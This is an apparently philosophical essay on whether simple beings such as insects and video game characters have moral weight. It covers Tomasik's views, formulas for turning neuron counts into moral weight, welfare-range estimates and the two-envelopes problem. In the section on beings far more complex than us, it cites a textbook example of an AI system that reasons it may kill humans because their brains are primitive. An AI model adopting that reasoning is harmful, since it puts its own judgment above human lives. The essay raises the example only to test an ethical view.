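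To apply Singer's principle, we need to know when pains in very different animals are equally intense. Tomasik argues that counting pain signals isn't enough, using the example of a man, Harry, and a snail, Sam. Harry is doing jumping jacks to music when 500 nerve cells signal pain in his knee. His brain is also generating 500 "I like this" messages, and he wonders whether to stop. After a minute only 50 cells are signalling pain, so he decides that his knee is fine and carries on. Sam is moving towards something that sexually arouses him, and his nervous system is generating 5 "I like this" messages. When he reaches it, an experimenter gives him a shock that produces 50 "ouch" messages, and he recoils at once.

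Harry and Sam both end up with 50 pain signals. Harry would say he barely noticed his, but if Sam could talk, he might describe the shock as one of his most painful recent experiences. If what matters is how the pain feels to the one suffering it, Sam's 50 signals seem much worse than Harry's.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who discussed these ideas with Tomasik, replied that the absolute number matters too. If we made all of Harry's pleasures and pains ten times weaker, he could still make most of the same choices, though he would no longer notice the faintest feelings. But he would remember his earlier experiences as stronger and richer. Tomasik answered that Sam would report the same thing if we weakened Sam's pleasures and pains. Shulman's point shows that the balance between pleasure and pain is not all that matters within one life, but we can't use it to compare Harry with Sam, because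 neither can remember being the other.

The example also gives too much weight to the other signals present at the time. A man lying in a silent room with a slightly stiff neck might have 5 pain signals and no pleasant ones, which is a worse balance than Sam's, but his pain is trivial. Tomasik more carefully suggests comparing an experience with the whole range of experiences the individual can have. The shock is then serious because it is near the bottom of Sam's range. Tomasik admits that it is hard to show that such a simple animal would trade away almost anything to avoid a shock, since it may not be able to consider the options. He instead makes the weaker claim that insects will give up something of value to escape a shock, whereas a person wouldn't give up a piece of cake to avoid a speck of dust.

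### Intensity and richness

If Sam's pain can be as intense as a man's, someone who gives it less weight needs another reason. Tomasik offers one in his essay on game characters, also on Reducing Suffering, by separating how intense an experience is from how rich it is. He quotes a reader who asked whether an insect hears a shout as a whisper, or sees colours as duller than we do. Tomasik thinks a bee's colours are not much greyer than ours, but that its brain does less with them, for example to sort what it sees into labelled objects. He believes human pain is likewise no more intense than a bee's but involves more mental processes.

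Nobody has checked how vivid a bee's colours are, or knows how to. The distinction is still useful because it exposes a common mistake. When a simple animal is in pain, its mind might contain little else, but we tend to imagine the pain as a faint version of our own, like a pinprick.

It is less clear that richness makes a pain worse. Tomasik compares a small community mourning someone it loved with a whole nation in mourning. The nation's grief is no more intense, but it is more widespread and includes things the community's lacks, such as national news coverage. Most of us, though, would say the nation's grief is worse because more people are grieving, and a person with a toothache is only one sufferer, however much is going on in her head.

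A person's richer mind can make a toothache worse, because she may dread the dentist or worry about the bill. But dread and worry are further suffering, which Singer's principle of equal consideration already counts. Her mind can also make the pain easier to bear, because she knows it will end. Some of what her mind adds, such as knowing which tooth hurts, doesn't affect how bad she feels. If a graded weighting counts only the processes that add to her suffering, it gives the same result as equal consideration. If it also counts the others, it gives her pain extra weight for things that don't make it worse.

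### People with severe disabilities

If complexity raises moral weight, people with severe cognitive disabilities would seem to count for less than other people. Most of us find that abhorrent. Tomasik notes that someone who holds this view can still give good practical reasons for treating all humans as equals, since people have used claims of superiority to justify terrible cruelty. These reasons support equal treatment as a policy, but on this view the disabled person's pain would still matter slightly less.

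Kagan tries to go further by appealing to what someone could have been. He uses "person" to mean an individual who is self-conscious and at least minimally rational. A severely disabled human who isn't a person could have been one if her development had gone differently, so Kagan calls her a modal person. He thinks this gives her a higher status than an animal with similar abilities, but a lower one than ours. Kagan says in the abstract of an earlier article that he is not confident such a view can be defended.

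DeGrazia (2016), in *Modal Personhood and Moral Status*, criticises the view that a being has higher status if it could have been a person. He gives the example of a kicker in American football who misses a field goal he could easily have scored. We may regret the miss more because he came so close, but his team still gets no points. DeGrazia also describes two infants who will never be conscious, one because of an accident of development in the womb and the other because of his genes. If someone's genes are essential to who he is, only the first infant could have been a person. On this view, only the first then has the higher status, which seems an odd reason to treat them differently.

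McMahan argues in *On 'Modal Personism'* that modal personism would protect very few people. On his view of what we are, which he admits is controversial, something that never has the capacity for consciousness could not have been one of us. Most severely impaired people lost the physical basis for becoming persons before they became conscious, so on this view they never could have been persons. He also asks why it should matter that someone could have become a person in the past, but not that someone still could. If Kagan includes those who still could, he has to include dogs once a genetic treatment can gradually turn a dog into a person. DeGrazia makes the same point about dogs.

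Modal personism might apply to game characters too. If a developer could gradually improve a soldier's program until he became self-conscious and rational, the soldier would also be someone who could have been a person. Kagan could reply that the result would be a new character, but McMahan and DeGrazia argue that an enhanced dog would still be the same dog, and it isn't obvious why gradual changes to a program should be different. *Kagan on Speciesism and Modal Personism* defends what it presents as the best version of the view, but also raises some problems that it describes as hard to answer.

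Ordinary people differ in their abilities too, which seems to give some of them a slightly higher status than others. Kagan replies that these differences are too small to matter in practice. He also argues that moral rules have to suit the people who will follow them, and that we would apply a system with hundreds of levels badly. He expects the best rules to have about half a dozen levels, perhaps one for persons and others for animals such as great apes, dogs, rabbits, fish and insects. Ordinary adults would all be on the same level.

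This makes most people count equally, but disappointingly, it does so because we are bad at telling them apart rather than because their differences are irrelevant to how much their pain matters. It also fits badly with Tomasik's view, because with so few levels, a Goomba and a soldier in *F.E.A.R.* could not have slightly different weights. Each would have to share the insects' level, go on a new level below it, or not count at all.

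### Beings far more complex than us

The second challenge is that if we may discount insects because they are simple, a being vastly more complex than us may discount us. Tomasik quotes a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which an AI system reads that people think it moral to kill annoying insects because insect brains are primitive. The system concludes that it may kill people, because their brains are primitive compared with its own. Tomasik also mentions moths that keep flying at a light. A superintelligence might see a depressed woman who doesn't know which medication would help her much as we may see those moths, as too stupid to matter.

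Kagan accepts that superior beings would count for more than we do, though he finds the thought humbling. According to Sebo, Kagan also holds that such beings would still have strong duties to us. Brouwer and van der Deijl think that a higher status would not entitle such beings to enslave us.

The steeper the hierarchy, the less reassuring this is. Suppose we would let 1,000 ants suffer to spare one person the same pain. A being as far above us as we are above ants could then let 1,000 of us suffer to spare itself. It would have duties to us only in the sense that we have duties to ants. We could avoid this by saying that status stops rising at the human level. Kagan considers that reply but points out that nothing about the normal human range of abilities seems special enough to explain why status should stop there.

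Tomasik separates the intensity of suffering from its richness. He imagines a post-human whose emotions are so much deeper than ours that our torture seems like a pinprick by comparison. If it really were a pinprick, perhaps no number of people in agony for years could outweigh five seconds of the post-human's agony. Tomasik rejects this conclusion because human agony is extreme suffering for the human. But he would still give one post-human more weight than one person, so he has to accept that the post-human may put its own pain ahead of ours.

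Our dislike of this conclusion doesn't prove it false, since we would dislike it even if it were true. But the conclusion is a good test of whether we believe in grading suffering by complexity or just like being ranked highest. Anyone who wants the superior being to respect a person's agony simply because it is agony has a reason to extend the same respect to a snail.

### The branch predictor

Giving simple and complex beings equal weight also has difficulties, which are worst if we judge each experience by its place in the individual's own range. Tomasik illustrates this with the branch predictor, a circuit in a computer processor. When a program reaches a step of the form "if this, do A, otherwise do B", the branch predictor guesses which applies so that the processor can start on that branch without waiting to find out. If the guess is wrong, the processor has to discard the work and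 start again, which takes a tiny amount of extra time.

We could describe the circuit as a very simple agent whose goal is to guess correctly. Each guess is either right or wrong, so a wrong guess is the worst thing that can happen to it. If each being's worst state counts the same, a wrong guess is as bad as a zebra being torn apart while conscious. A circuit that made a billion guesses a second and got 99 per cent of them right would still reach its worst state 10 million times a second.

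Tomasik notes that the result depends on how we describe the goal. If the circuit's goal is to keep delays short, its worst outcome is an endless delay, which hardly ever happens. This makes the example less alarming, but it also shows that a very simple system has no fixed range, since describing its goal differently can turn a minor setback into a catastrophe.

Singer can dismiss the branch predictor more easily. *Study Guide Peter Singer's Animal Liberation* quotes his claim that sentience is "the only defensible boundary" of concern for others. A circuit that feels nothing has no pain to compare with the zebra's. The example is a problem only for someone who accepts equality and, like Tomasik, is willing to see a little sentience in anything that behaves as if it had a goal.

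Such a person might set a minimum level of complexity and apply equality only above it. Arbitrary thresholds are a common problem, and the problem is most serious here, because one extra neuron could move a being from counting for nothing to counting as much as a person. In Kagan's scheme, a small difference can only move an animal to the next level. Tomasik prefers a weight that rises gradually.

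A minimum based on sentience would be less arbitrary, but it wouldn't fix the original comparison, which matches experiences by where they fall in each creature's range. Imagine a creature that is certainly sentient but can feel only a mild itch or nothing at all. The itch is the worst thing it can feel, so it would count as much as torture under any minimum that includes this creature. It is more plausible that experiences count equally when they feel equally bad. Sam's shock then matters a great deal only if it feels terrible to him, and it might not, even if it is the worst thing a snail can feel.

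### A prejudice for complexity

Tomasik can't easily accept this repair, because he denies that pain has an objective magnitude. So he explains giving a game character much less weight than a human by his own "prejudice to care more about complex and intelligent things", without claiming that the character suffers less.

In the essay on brain size, he says he is undecided. He suspects that grading appeals partly because it is elegant, and asks whether ethics should depend on what matters to other organisms instead of on what we find beautiful. He also worries that giving more weight to bigger brains means siding with the powerful, when perhaps the "little guy" should count for more. He is inclined to care somewhat about both brain size and the fact that each animal is an individual.

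This is consistent with the rest of Tomasik's view, but it means his argument supports giving game characters a tiny weight only for readers who share his preference for complexity and also care a little about crude goal-seeking. Readers who accept that the soldier's death is terrible for him, and don't mind that he is simple, should give it a great deal of weight. Readers with an even stronger preference for complexity can ignore the soldier altogether without making any mistake that Tomasik could point to.

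Singer condemns favouring our own species as a bias like racism. A preference for intelligent beings can look like a similar bias, since we are the most intelligent animals we know. Kagan would deny that this preference is mere prejudice, but his case relies on the intuitions that Sebo distrusts.

Someone could give a game character little weight without this preference, because they think it very unlikely that the character feels anything or think that any feeling it has is slight. Both are claims about the character that evidence could overturn. On either view, making its program more complex would raise the character's weight only if that made feeling more likely or more intense.

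## Turning a measure of complexity into a moral weight

Anyone who bases moral weight on complexity must also decide how quickly the weight falls as complexity falls. If a game character is a thousand times simpler than a cockroach, it might matter a thousandth as much, a tenth as much or not at all, and all of these are compatible with the idea that simpler beings matter less.

Most attempts to turn complexity into a numerical moral weight start from neuron counts. Neuron counts measure complexity badly, but they are easy to calculate with, and we could apply the same conversion rules to a better measure. For simplicity, suppose a human has 100 billion neurons and a cockroach has 1 million, so the human has 100,000 times as many.

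### Four rules

The simplest rule makes weight proportional to the number of neurons, so that a human matters as much as 100,000 cockroaches. Tomasik's essay on brain size, on the website Reducing Suffering, discusses an argument for this rule that the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered. In the argument, a mind runs on a computer, and someone uses insulation to split every wire lengthwise into two thinner ones that carry the same signals. This produces two computers, each doing what the original did. If the split creates no extra experience, each computer must matter half as much as the original, which suggests that value depends on size.

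Bostrom rejects the argument. He thinks the insulation does turn one mind into two, because a change in one half would no longer affect the other. Tomasik is inclined to agree. In any case, the argument would support giving weight to the thickness of the wires, but hardly anyone thinks a person with thicker nerves matters more.

Another rule raises the number of neurons to a power:

weight = n^α

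Here n is the number of neurons and α is a number between 0 and 1. If α were 1, weight would be proportional to n, and if it were 0, every brain would have the same weight. In between, weight increases with n, but less than proportionally.

Tomasik has several reasons for giving small brains more weight per neuron. A human has about 105,000 times as many neurons as a bee, but a bee may devote a larger share of its brain to pain. Its brain also has to be small and efficient, and he compares it to the software in a hearing aid, which may do the same job as a much bulkier program on a supercomputer. He also compares a neuron in a small brain to an employee of a start-up, who makes more difference to the company than one of many accountants at a big firm.

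He chooses α by intuition. He feels that a human matters at most 100 times as much as a cockroach, and since

100,000^(2/5) = 100

he finds α = 2/5 plausible, though he calls the whole approach "quick-and-dirty". The formula is therefore no evidence that a human matters 100 times as much as a cockroach, because he picked the exponent to give that answer. It only extends his intuition about one pair of animals to all the others. The intuition isn't very stable either. In *Two Envelopes Problem for Brain Size and Moral Uncertainty* on Reducing Suffering, he suggests that one human's suffering might count as much as that of thousands of insects. Even a ratio of 1,000 would raise α to 3/5.

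The power rule does work well for one earlier case. When the mad scientist divides a brain between two people, each has half the neurons, and so (1/2)^(2/5), or about 0.76, of the original person's moral weight. Together they count for about 1.5 times as much as the original, which fits Tomasik's guess that most people would give the two more concern than the one, but perhaps not twice as much.

A curve that levels off favours small brains even more. Tomasik quotes someone who prefers a curve of this sort and wouldn't be surprised if it flattened out before it reached fish or even insects. A simple version is

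weight = n ÷ (n + k)

where k is the number of neurons that earns half the maximum weight. If k is 1 million, a cockroach gets 1/2 and a human gets almost exactly 1. The human's other 99,999 million neurons only double its weight.

Finally, a threshold gives no weight to brains below a certain size. We can apply any of the other rules to larger brains or count them all equally.

### One injury and a whole life

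The right rule may also depend on whether we are comparing single injuries or whole lives. Tomasik argues that the harm done by a single injury grows more slowly with brain size than the suffering in a whole life does.

He pictures a human brain as 1 million parts, each about the size of an insect's brain. Suppose that a tenth of them, 100,000, are suffering at any given moment. Someone then punches the person in the face, and the number rises to 200,000. The punch has made an extra 100,000 parts suffer, not the whole million. Since

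1,000,000^(5/6) = 100,000

he suggests that the harm of an injury grows roughly as the 5/6 power of brain size.

If an insect suffers for a tenth of the time, it suffers for one minute in ten ordinary minutes. The person's brain has 100,000 suffering parts throughout the same ten minutes, which adds up to 1 million minutes of suffering. So the person suffers a million times as much as the insect, exactly in proportion to brain size.

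The general idea is sensible, but the exponent has much weaker support because it comes from a single invented example. Suppose an injury always makes an extra tenth of a large brain's parts suffer. In a brain with 1,000 parts, that would be 100 parts, whereas the 5/6 power gives about 316. If the share is fixed, harm grows in proportion to size among large brains. Tomasik admits his numbers are contrived. He also says he cares more about a real insect than about a part of a human brain with the same number of neurons, because the insect is more autonomous.

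The distinction matters for games because a typical enemy exists for only a few seconds before the player injures or kills it. Its life contains little apart from the injury, and Tomasik thinks the difference in moral weight between simple and complex creatures is smallest for injuries.

### The weight of a Norn

A Norn, the creature in *Creatures* that learns from being slapped, has about 1,000 simulated neurons, a thousandth as many as a cockroach. If we count them like living neurons, the rules give these weights:

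| Rule | Cockroach as a share of a human | Norn as a share of a cockroach | Norn as a share of a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 1/100,000 | 1/1,000 | 1/100,000,000 |
| Power, α = 2/5 | 1/100 | 1/16 | 1/1,600 |
| Levelling off, k = 1 million | 1/2 | 1/500 | 1/1,000 |
| Equal weight above 100,000 neurons | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The proportional rule gives the Norn a tiny weight, as Tomasik's claim about game characters requires. But under the exponent that seemed modest for insects, a Norn matters a sixteenth as much as a cockroach, which hardly anyone would call extremely small.

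A simulated neuron is far simpler than a living one, which releases chemicals, pumps ions and expresses genes. Tomasik thinks the processes inside living cells might give a real brain more weight than a simulated one, though he leaves open how much more. If we treat all 1,000 of the Norn's neurons as equivalent to one living neuron, the power rule still gives the Norn 1/250 of a cockroach's weight and 1/25,000 of a human's. To reduce its weight to a millionth of a cockroach's, we would have to treat its whole brain as equivalent to a billionth of a living neuron.

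This happens because the weight falls only to about 40 per cent of its previous value each time the number of neurons falls tenfold. Tomasik chose that rate by thinking about humans and cockroaches, but the formula also applies it to much simpler systems, which he wasn't thinking about.

Tomasik also considers giving every individual a fixed amount of weight, w, on top of whatever its brain size earns:

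weight = n + w

This formula favours the Norn even more. For a human to matter about 1,000 times as much as a cockroach, w has to be about 100 million. The cockroach then gets a weight of 101 million and the Norn 100,001,000, which is 99 per cent as much. Tomasik rejects the formula because it would similarly give an insect and a bacterium almost equal weight. He prefers a weight that grows less than proportionally "at least above a certain minimal threshold", which leaves open how to weigh very simple systems.

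A steeper rule for small brains could make the Norn's weight extremely small. For example, if we kept α = 2/5 above 1 million neurons and used the square of the number of neurons below that, the Norn would have a millionth of a cockroach's weight. Someone on an internet forum suggested to Tomasik that squares might be relevant to brains in general, by analogy with Metcalfe's law, under which the value of a telecommunications network is proportional to the square of its number of users because each user can connect to every other. But a human neuron has about 7,000 connections on average, not billions, so the analogy is a poor reason for squaring.

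Steep rules also have absurd results for large brains. Tomasik points out that under the most extreme ones, a person with 0.00001 per cent more neurons than everyone else would outweigh the rest of humanity. So the rule should be steep only for very small brains, which is hard to justify without appealing to the answer we want. We could say that very small brains lack some abilities entirely, such as weighing harm against reward, but if those abilities are what matter, we should measure them instead of counting neurons.

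A threshold is simpler, but it gives the Norn a weight of exactly zero, whereas Tomasik claims the weight is above zero.

The remaining option is to change the measure. A Norn has about 5,000 connections between its neurons, or five per neuron. If we count connections instead of neurons and keep α = 2/5, its weight falls from 1/1,600 of a human's to about 1/29,000. This is closer to what most people would expect, but still higher. Tomasik mentions energy use as another possible measure for animals, but it would not work for games, because a modern console uses more power than a human brain. Goombas and the soldiers in *F.E.A.R.* have no neurons or connections to count, so they need a different measure.

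### Where Tomasik places game characters

Tomasik doesn't use any of these formulas to weigh game characters. In his essay on Reducing Suffering, he says that if human sentience is a boulder, a present-day game character's might be a grain of sand. A boulder a metre across has a billion times the volume of a grain a millimetre across. He surely didn't intend the comparison to be that precise, but it suggests a much bigger gap than 1,600 to 1.

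He thinks insects are far more sophisticated than current game characters, and that plants may be a closer match because they too mostly respond to their surroundings in fixed ways. Some characters seem cleverer than plants because they search for the best route to a target, but slime moulds, which are even less like animals than most game characters are, can also find the shortest path between two points. He suspects that a few very complex characters come close to the simplest insects in moral importance.

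He also suggests that game characters may matter many times more per second than a small plant because games are so violent. This reason concerns how much harm a character suffers, not how much weight each harm gets, so a plant that was shot every few seconds might matter as much per second as a game character.

Tomasik's ranking is more believable than the figure of 1/16, but less informative. Many people give plants no weight, so for them a character that ranks with plants has no weight either. The ranking can't come from neuron counts, since plants have no neurons. He lists features that should raise a character's weight, including intelligence, adaptability and responsiveness to injury, but doesn't say how much each one adds. A Norn rates highly on these features. If it is one of the few elaborate characters he has in mind, the power rule may give it a weight close to his, but his weights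 would have to drop much more steeply from the Norn to the Goomba than the rule's do.

### Welfare ranges

We could try to estimate how strongly different animals can feel, rather than choose a rule by intuition. Researchers at Rethink Priorities did this for 11 farmed species. They assume that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them, and that welfare consists only of pleasant and unpleasant experiences. On these assumptions, a simple animal's pain counts for less only if it is less intense.

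The central concept is the welfare range, the distance between the best and worst states an animal can be in at a moment. Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates* explains how it would affect a decision. Suppose a chicken's range is a tenth of a human's, and that both extend equally far above and below neutral. Suppose also that a chicken in a conventional cage is halfway from neutral to its worst possible state, and a chicken in a cage-free system is a quarter of the way. Moving the chicken from the cage to the cage-free system then gains a quarter of the negative half of its range. That equals 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 of the positive half of a human's range, so a year in the cage-free system instead of the cage is worth as much as 0.025 years of healthy human life.

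Nobody can measure the intensity of an animal's feelings directly, so the researchers relied on indirect evidence:

1. They made assumptions about what feelings are for. Feelings might tell an animal that something is good or bad, give it a common scale for comparing options, or help it learn.
2. They chose over 100 traits that might show how well developed these functions are. One is reversal learning, the ability to stop doing something that used to bring a reward and switch to something else.
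3. They searched the scientific literature for evidence of each trait in each species.
4. They combined the evidence in several models, and used repeated random sampling to produce a spread of possible ranges for each species.

They then adjusted the results for the possibility that some animals experience more moments per second than others. Their evidence was how fast a light can flicker before the animal sees it as steady. They gave only a 40 per cent chance that this flicker rate roughly tracks the speed of experience, even in ideal conditions, so they applied only part of the adjustment. Finally, they adjusted for the probability that the species is sentient.

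Some of the results, with a human's range as 1, are:

| Animal | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 |
| Chicken | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 |
| Octopus | 0.004 | 0.213 | 1.471 |
| Bee | 0 | 0.071 | 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0 | 0.056 | 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 |
| Silkworm | 0 | 0.002 | 0.073 |

The intervals are very wide, and the one for a shrimp's welfare range runs from zero to more than a human's. The median for bees is higher than the median for salmon, which the researchers find implausible, but the intervals overlap so much that the order means little.

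The bee's median is still about 7 times what the power rule would give an animal with 1 million neurons, and 7,000 times what the proportional rule would. The researchers suspect that humans differ from other animals mainly by having a greater variety of feelings, and on their assumptions variety probably doesn't matter. If so, an animal could be far simpler than us and still feel pain almost as intensely.

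The philosopher Bob Fischer led the effort to turn this work into a book, *Weighing Animal Welfare* (Oxford University Press, 2024), which presents its results as tentative. In *New Open Access Book*, Fischer says the basic method is unchanged. He stands by the main conclusion that many farmed animals can probably feel pain not much less intense than the worst human pain.

The researchers are sceptical of neuron counts, and nothing in their method implies that welfare range scales as a power of neuron count down to the simulated brains of game characters. If it did, an exponent of about 0.23 would match the bee's median estimate and give a Norn about a fifth of the bee's welfare range.

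Scoring a character on the traits themselves would be more faithful to the method, but it would work badly. The researchers mostly record a trait as present or absent, because the literature rarely allows anything finer. They admit this is crude for animals. It would be much worse for characters, because a programmer can write a minimal version of reversal learning in a few lines, or give a dragon some parental care by making it guard its eggs. A character could gain traits as easily as the hypothetical guard met the criteria for sentience. A developer could exploit the speed adjustment just as easily by running the game faster.

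The method also relies on animals having evolved. In *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project* (2024), Derek Shiller points out that play, for instance, may be better evidence about a chicken than about a fruit fly, which is less closely related to us. Shiller, who worked on these questions at Rethink Priorities, says he would not endorse "straightforwardly extending the methodology to non-biological systems".

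Even a good estimate of a character's range would leave most of the question open, because we would still have to multiply it by the probability that the character feels anything. The researchers see no good argument for putting this probability below 1 per cent for the invertebrates they studied, but they set no such minimum for programs. Suppose a character would have a hundredth of a human's range if it were sentient, and has a one-in-a-million chance of being sentient. Its expected range is then one hundred-millionth of a human's. Almost all of that reduction comes from doubt about whether the character feels anything, not from its simplicity.

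### The two-envelopes problem

Uncertainty about weights causes a stranger problem when we try to average them. Suppose we think a bee is equally likely to matter as much as 10 game characters or as much as 1,000. The obvious average is

(10 + 1,000) ÷ 2 = 505

so a bee is worth 505 characters. But we could also say that a character is worth either a tenth or a thousandth of a bee. The average is then

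(1/10 + 1/1,000) ÷ 2 = 0.0505

which makes a bee worth only about 20 characters. We haven't changed our minds about anything except which unit to use.

The choice of unit can affect what we should do. Suppose we can spare either one bee or 100 characters from an injury. If we average in characters, the bee is worth 505 of them, so we should spare the bee. But if we average in bees, the 100 characters are together worth about five bees, so we should spare the characters.

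A similar puzzle involves two envelopes of money, one containing twice as much as the other. You pick one at random. If yours contains x, the other seems equally likely to contain 2x or x/2, which averages 1.25x, so it seems you should switch. But by the same reasoning, you should then switch back.

To compare the average moral weights of a bee and a game character, we need to know which weight we are uncertain about, as well as the possible ratios between them. Suppose we know that a bee is worth 1,000 units, but a character is equally likely to be worth 100 or 1. The character is worth 50.5 units on average, so the bee is worth about 20 characters. Now suppose we know that a character is worth 1 unit, but the bee is equally likely to be worth 10 or 1,000. The bee is worth 505 units on average, or 505 characters. In both cases, the possible ratios are 10 to 1 and 1,000 to 1.

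Shiller proposes holding the value of human experience fixed, because we know from our own lives how bad pain feels. If you have a migraine, learning how much chickens suffer by comparison shouldn't make it feel any better or worse. New information about the ratio of chicken to human suffering should therefore change only our estimate for chickens.

Neither bees nor characters are human, so to compare them we have to estimate the value of both in human units. If we can estimate the bee's value fairly well but know almost nothing about the character's, the ratio of the bee's value to the character's will be closer to 20 to 1 than to 505 to 1. This favours the character, because the average depends mostly on the possibility that it matters a tenth as much as a bee.

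Several people objected to Shiller's proposal in comments on his post. One, writing as titotal, imagined a human and an alien who each see a companion in danger and can save only one of the two companions. Suppose each thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the other species has a tenth as many neurons as their own, a 50 per cent chance that it has the same number and a 25 per cent chance that it has ten times as many. If weight is proportional to neurons, the human calculates that an alien is worth

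0.25 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 3.025

humans. The alien calculates that a human is worth 3.025 aliens. Each would save the other's companion, although their situations are exactly alike.

Lukas Finnveden added that someone who had forgotten what any experience feels like would have no reason to favour either species. This person would therefore accept a penny to switch from helping an alien to helping a human. Once they started feeling things again, they would treat the value of human experience as fixed and pay two pennies to switch back. They would end up a penny worse off, and could have predicted this from the start.

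Shiller admits these results are a bit weird, but replies that humans and aliens have different evidence, since each knows only what its own experience is like. Michael St. Jules, another commenter, adds that real people never face Finnveden's situation, because they learned about pain by feeling it. This seems a fair reply to the amnesia case, but it doesn't entirely remove the oddness of the alien case, where each side knows that the other is reasoning in the same way.

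Shiller's proposal depends on there being a fact about how much each being feels. Tomasik agrees that we can average over uncertain facts if we choose a consistent unit. Suppose he cared only about how often certain pleasure-related neurons fired, and he knew the rate in humans but not in elephants. He could use the human rate as his unit and calculate the elephants' expected value without paradox.

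But Tomasik thinks much of our uncertainty about simple minds is about what to value. One moral view might give a character a tenth of a bee's weight, while another gives it a thousandth. Each view fixes only the ratio between the two weights, so we could multiply all its values by 1,000 without changing which choices are best under it. But doing so would make that view dominate an average of the two. He sees no correct way to put the views on a common scale.

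One artificial way to put the views on a common scale is to give each view's worst outcome a value of 0 and its best outcome a value of 1. Suppose we can spare either one bee or 100 characters, and the best outcome would be sparing them all and the worst sparing none. Sparing the bee is then worth 10/110, or 1/11, on the view that a bee is worth 10 characters, and 1,000/1,100, or 10/11, on the view that it is worth 1,000. The average is 1/2 for either choice, so the two are equally good under this rule. Tomasik doubts that the rule works in general. If we were unsure whether to care about all animals or only about ourselves, it would probably favour selfishness, because it is much easier to get close to the best outcome for one person than for every animal on Earth.

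Shiller thinks we can sometimes compare moral views through something they agree on. If two views value simple pain to the same degree and for the same reasons, but one gives extra weight to complex pain, we can use simple pain as a common unit. So if both views agree about the character's pain, and one gives much more extra weight to the bee's, we should average using the character's pain as the unit, which gives 505 to 1. This method favours the more complex being, whereas fixing the human value tends to favour the simpler one.

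This method would be hard to apply to Tomasik's own uncertainty, which is partly about how much a character's crude reactions matter at all. Shiller discusses a view he attributes to Tomasik and Carl Shulman, that deciding which states count as suffering is partly a moral question. He finds this view more convincing for insects than for chickens, and it is presumably even more convincing for game characters.

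Tomasik prefers not to average such views. He imagines a parliament where each moral view has a faction and the factions bargain over how he uses his time and money. A faction that gives game characters a tenth of a bee's weight would be unlikely to win much money for them. But it might persuade the others not to leave a violent game running overnight for no reason, since they would lose nothing by turning it off.

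## Whether a game character's weight is tiny or zero

Most people would give a game character no moral weight, usually because they think it feels nothing. If they are right, it doesn't matter how we convert complexity into weight, because nothing good or bad ever happens to the character.

### Nobody to harm

Someone asked on the website AskPhilosophers whether players have a duty to help a video game character in need. The philosopher Thomas Pogge (2011) answered that he saw no moral reason to help or protect such characters, because they have no interests that being shot on screen could harm.

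Neely (2019), in *The Ethics of Choice in Single-Player Video Games*, also ties moral standing to having interests, and compares game characters to people in dreams. In the fantasy game *Arcanum*, a player who blows up a bridge learns at the end that the town beyond it declined from lack of trade. Neely thinks this can count as a harm within the world of the game, but outside that world the townspeople are fictional and nobody can harm them.

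But a game character is a running program as well as a fiction. The soldier in *F.E.A.R.* bleeds only in the story, but a real program makes him dodge. In his essay on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik makes a similar point about a *Legend of Zelda* game, where something physical in the console stops the hero from walking through dungeon walls, even though the console contains no stone walls. Neely acknowledges that characters exist as bits on a machine, but says this is rarely what concerns us ethically. To conclude that the soldier's weight is zero, we need a reason to think that the program has no interests either.

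The usual reason for giving a game character zero weight is that nothing can be good or bad for something that has no feelings. *Response to Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, a forum post, asks how losing harms a chess engine if it experiences nothing. The engine failed to reach its goal, but that doesn't seem bad for anyone. Making the engine a thousand times more complex would not obviously change that.

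In *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, Smithies argues that a being has moral status only if it can feel pleasure or displeasure. These feelings include more than bodily sensations, since an injured motorcyclist whose whole body is numb can still feel pleased that he survived.

Smithies distinguishes being valuable from having a welfare. Something has a welfare if things can go well or badly for it. He borrows an example from the philosopher G. E. Moore, who imagined two worlds that nobody will ever see, one very beautiful and the other a heap of filth. The beautiful world seems better, but it isn't better for anyone. Similarly, it would be monstrous to destroy a rainforest to shorten your drive to work, even though Smithies thinks a rainforest has no welfare.

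This distinction helps explain why complexity can seem to matter in games. A studio that deleted the only copy of an ingenious character would destroy something worth keeping, and the more ingenious the character, the greater the loss. The same is true of burning a painting, though we don't think that hurts the painting.

### Zombies and Vulcans

Philosophers test the sentience requirement with imaginary beings called zombies, which behave exactly as we do but have no experiences. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers describes a runaway trolley that will kill either one conscious human or five zombies. He would save the human. The zombies' behaviour is just as complex as the human's, so anyone who agrees with him must think that complex behaviour isn't enough to make a being matter as much as we do.

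Complex behaviour could still be enough to make a being without consciousness matter a little, so Chalmers considers a choice between saving one conscious chicken and a whole planet of zombies. If zombies have no moral weight, we should save the chicken. Chalmers finds his intuitions unclear, but says that in practice he would save the zombies. Smithies suggests that zombies, like rainforests, may be worth preserving because conscious beings value them. That can't fully explain Chalmers's choice, because he would save them even if their effects on others didn't count. His own reason is that he isn't certain enough that zombies don't matter.

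Chalmers and Smithies also disagree about which experiences matter. Chalmers imagines Vulcans (named after the aliens in *Star Trek*) who see, think and pursue projects but never feel anything pleasant or unpleasant. He thinks killing a Vulcan is about as bad as killing a human. To support this, he considers people whose pleasures and pains are extremely faint. If they matter as much as anyone else, it would be strange if losing that last trace of feeling made them worthless.

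Smithies replies that Chalmers has no good explanation of why Vulcans have moral status and zombies don't. Chalmers could say that consciousness is valuable in itself, but a beautiful world is also valuable in itself, and that doesn't give it a welfare. The challenge is fair, although many people will be more sure that killing a Vulcan is wrong than they are of any explanation of why.

For present-day game characters, the dispute makes little difference. If the soldier in *F.E.A.R.* has no experiences, his weight is zero on Smithies's view, and probably on Chalmers's too.

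### Feeling as one component of emotion

Tomasik often hears the objection that game characters don't monitor themselves in the way that would make them conscious. He replies that monitoring is only one part of an emotion, and he isn't convinced that it is the only part that matters. He uses a scheme by the psychologist Klaus Scherer, who divides emotion into five components. Tomasik thinks that all five appear in game characters in a very crude form. The examples in the last column come from characters described earlier:

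| Component | What it does | A crude version in a game |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Evaluates objects and events | A soldier's program registers that the player is aiming at him |
| Neurophysiological | Regulates the body | A Norn's simulated chemicals |
| Motivational | Prepares and directs action | The soldier's goal of dodging |
| Motor expression | Communicates the reaction | A scream |
| Subjective feeling | Monitors the internal state and how it relates to the surroundings | A count of hit points |

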